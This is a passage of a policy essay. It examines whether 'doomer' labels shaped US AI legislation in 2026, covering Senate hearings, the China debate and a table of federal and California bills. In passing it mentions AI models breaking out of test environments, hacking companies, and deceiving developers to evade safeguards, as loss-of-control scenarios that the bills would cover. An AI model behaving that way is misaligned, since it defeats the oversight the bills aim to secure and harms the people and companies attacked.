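Kokotajlo also answered the charge of regulatory capture. He said that if the companies really slowed down, the rate of progress towards automated research would visibly fall, and people could tell that the talk of slowing down was sincere. This is a good test of sincerity but a weaker test of capture, because two leading companies could agree to slow down and still use the new rules to keep competitors out. A visible slowdown therefore shouldn't reassure Cruz and Knott, who were worried about exactly that.

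Neither Liu nor LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports any senator calling Kokotajlo a doomer. The main disagreement was about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, found it hard to believe that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. Members of both parties hesitated to slow AI down because of China, a reason unrelated to whether the forecast is hype.

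Hawley distrusted the companies' motives as much as Cruz did, but favored a harsh policy rather than a light-touch one. He complained that they would love regulation "except that they want to write all the regulations". Cruz concluded that Congress should not give the companies what they asked for, while Hawley wanted them to pay for the damage they cause. Hawley was unsure that AI would drive humanity extinct but was deeply worried about cyberattacks, and he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack people.

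Hawley invited Kokotajlo without sharing his fear of extinction, so a label that mocks that fear had little bearing on the invitation. Other politicians invited people whom officials had attacked more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra to brief senators privately in September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5, three weeks after Sacks suggested that somebody had orchestrated his resignation. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say at that hearing how large the risk was.

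### The bills pending in December

By early December, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to oversee advanced AI, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban part of it. The table includes California's two bills for comparison.

| Bill | Sponsors | Strongest power over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Democrat | Developers must be able to shut it down; the state can sue over harm | Vetoed |
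| SB 53 (2025) | Democrat | None; developers publish plans and report incidents | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Three from each party in July; no Republican on the revised version | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Pending |
| MONITOR Act | Democrat | Government must approve a model before release | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Two Democrats, one Republican | Government can block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
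| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | One independent, one Democrat | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced in September |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three oversight bills. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. A federal body could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

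That last power makes little sense unless one takes the possibility of a takeoff seriously, yet the sponsors hardly mention a takeoff in public. None of the three mentions extinction in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, talks about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" and likes that Utah could set its own safeguards. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, refers to a "growing chorus of warnings from experts".

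The draft's schedule is slow relative to short AI timelines. Most measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost at once. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, which would be quick, those measures would start around the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by then, but someone who regards his forecast as hype has no reason to object to the delay.

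*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) offers another way to avoid arguing about extinction. Its July text sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as SB 53 does. These thresholds are so far below extinction that a member of Congress can vote for the bill while thinking that extinction is absurd. The bill still covers scenarios from the extinction debate, since a reportable "critical safety incident" includes loss of control and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards.

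The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its Republican sponsors, at least for now. Labels are an unlikely reason, since Obernolte had been warning of an AI Chernobyl. He had presented the July version partly as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", in the words of Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the new version leaves stronger state laws alone. Trahan says she is still talking to him. None of the three oversight bills overrides stronger state laws, a remarkable change from the ten-year ban of 2025. (It wasn't a steady retreat. Senators drafting a separate bill in September still wanted to override state laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.)

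Sanders and Casar made no attempt to sound moderate in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence to include any AI able to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" or to "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would ban human-level AI too. Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and notes that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules.

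Companies have lobbied throughout, and their lobbying has not always matched their warnings. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. If a weak law passes, that draft is more likely to explain it than the word "doomer" is.

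### Blocking laws, expressing positions or changing arguments

If the labels blocked laws, at least one decision-maker would have acted differently without them. Newsom in 2024 is the only plausible example here, and his signing of SB 53 counts against that explanation. Bills in Congress face much more general obstacles. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Contempt for "doomers" can hardly explain why so many AI bills stalled at the same point.

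There is better evidence that politicians' positions come first. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. If party determines politicians' policy positions more than their expectations about AI do, a Republican who says "gloom and doom" may be expressing a general dislike of regulation rather than a view about AI in 2027.

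The same survey suggests that the labels did not stop support for regulating AI from growing. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Over the same year, ChatGPT came out, warnings of extinction reached the newspapers, and columnists began complaining about doomers. Support might have risen further without the complaints, and the survey covered local officials, not members of Congress, but one would not expect a Republican majority for regulation if ridicule had worked well.

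Whether labels changed how people argue for bills is harder to judge. Transparency did replace liability in California between 2024 and 2025, and children were central to the defeat of preemption. But labels may not explain either, because children had their own advocates and transparency was the least demanding thing to ask of companies. Ridicule also does not seem to have driven extinction out of the argument, even in September 2026, when the president was calling it a hoax. On September 16, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders about "plausibly existential risks to humanity". It included groups best known for protecting consumers and families, such as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Yet the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, puts extinction first and mentions chatbot rules for children only near the end.

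The labels may have affected how people argued, but only among those who needed Republican votes. Sanders, who had no realistic hope of getting them, wrote about the disempowerment of humanity. Lawler, Maloy and their Democratic partners talked about homework, hacked companies and keeping people in control. They might have chosen those words anyway, because an attack that has already happened persuades more people than a forecast does. Drafts of their speeches and press releases would show whether anyone removed "extinction" for fear of sounding like a doomer, but congressional offices rarely publish drafts.
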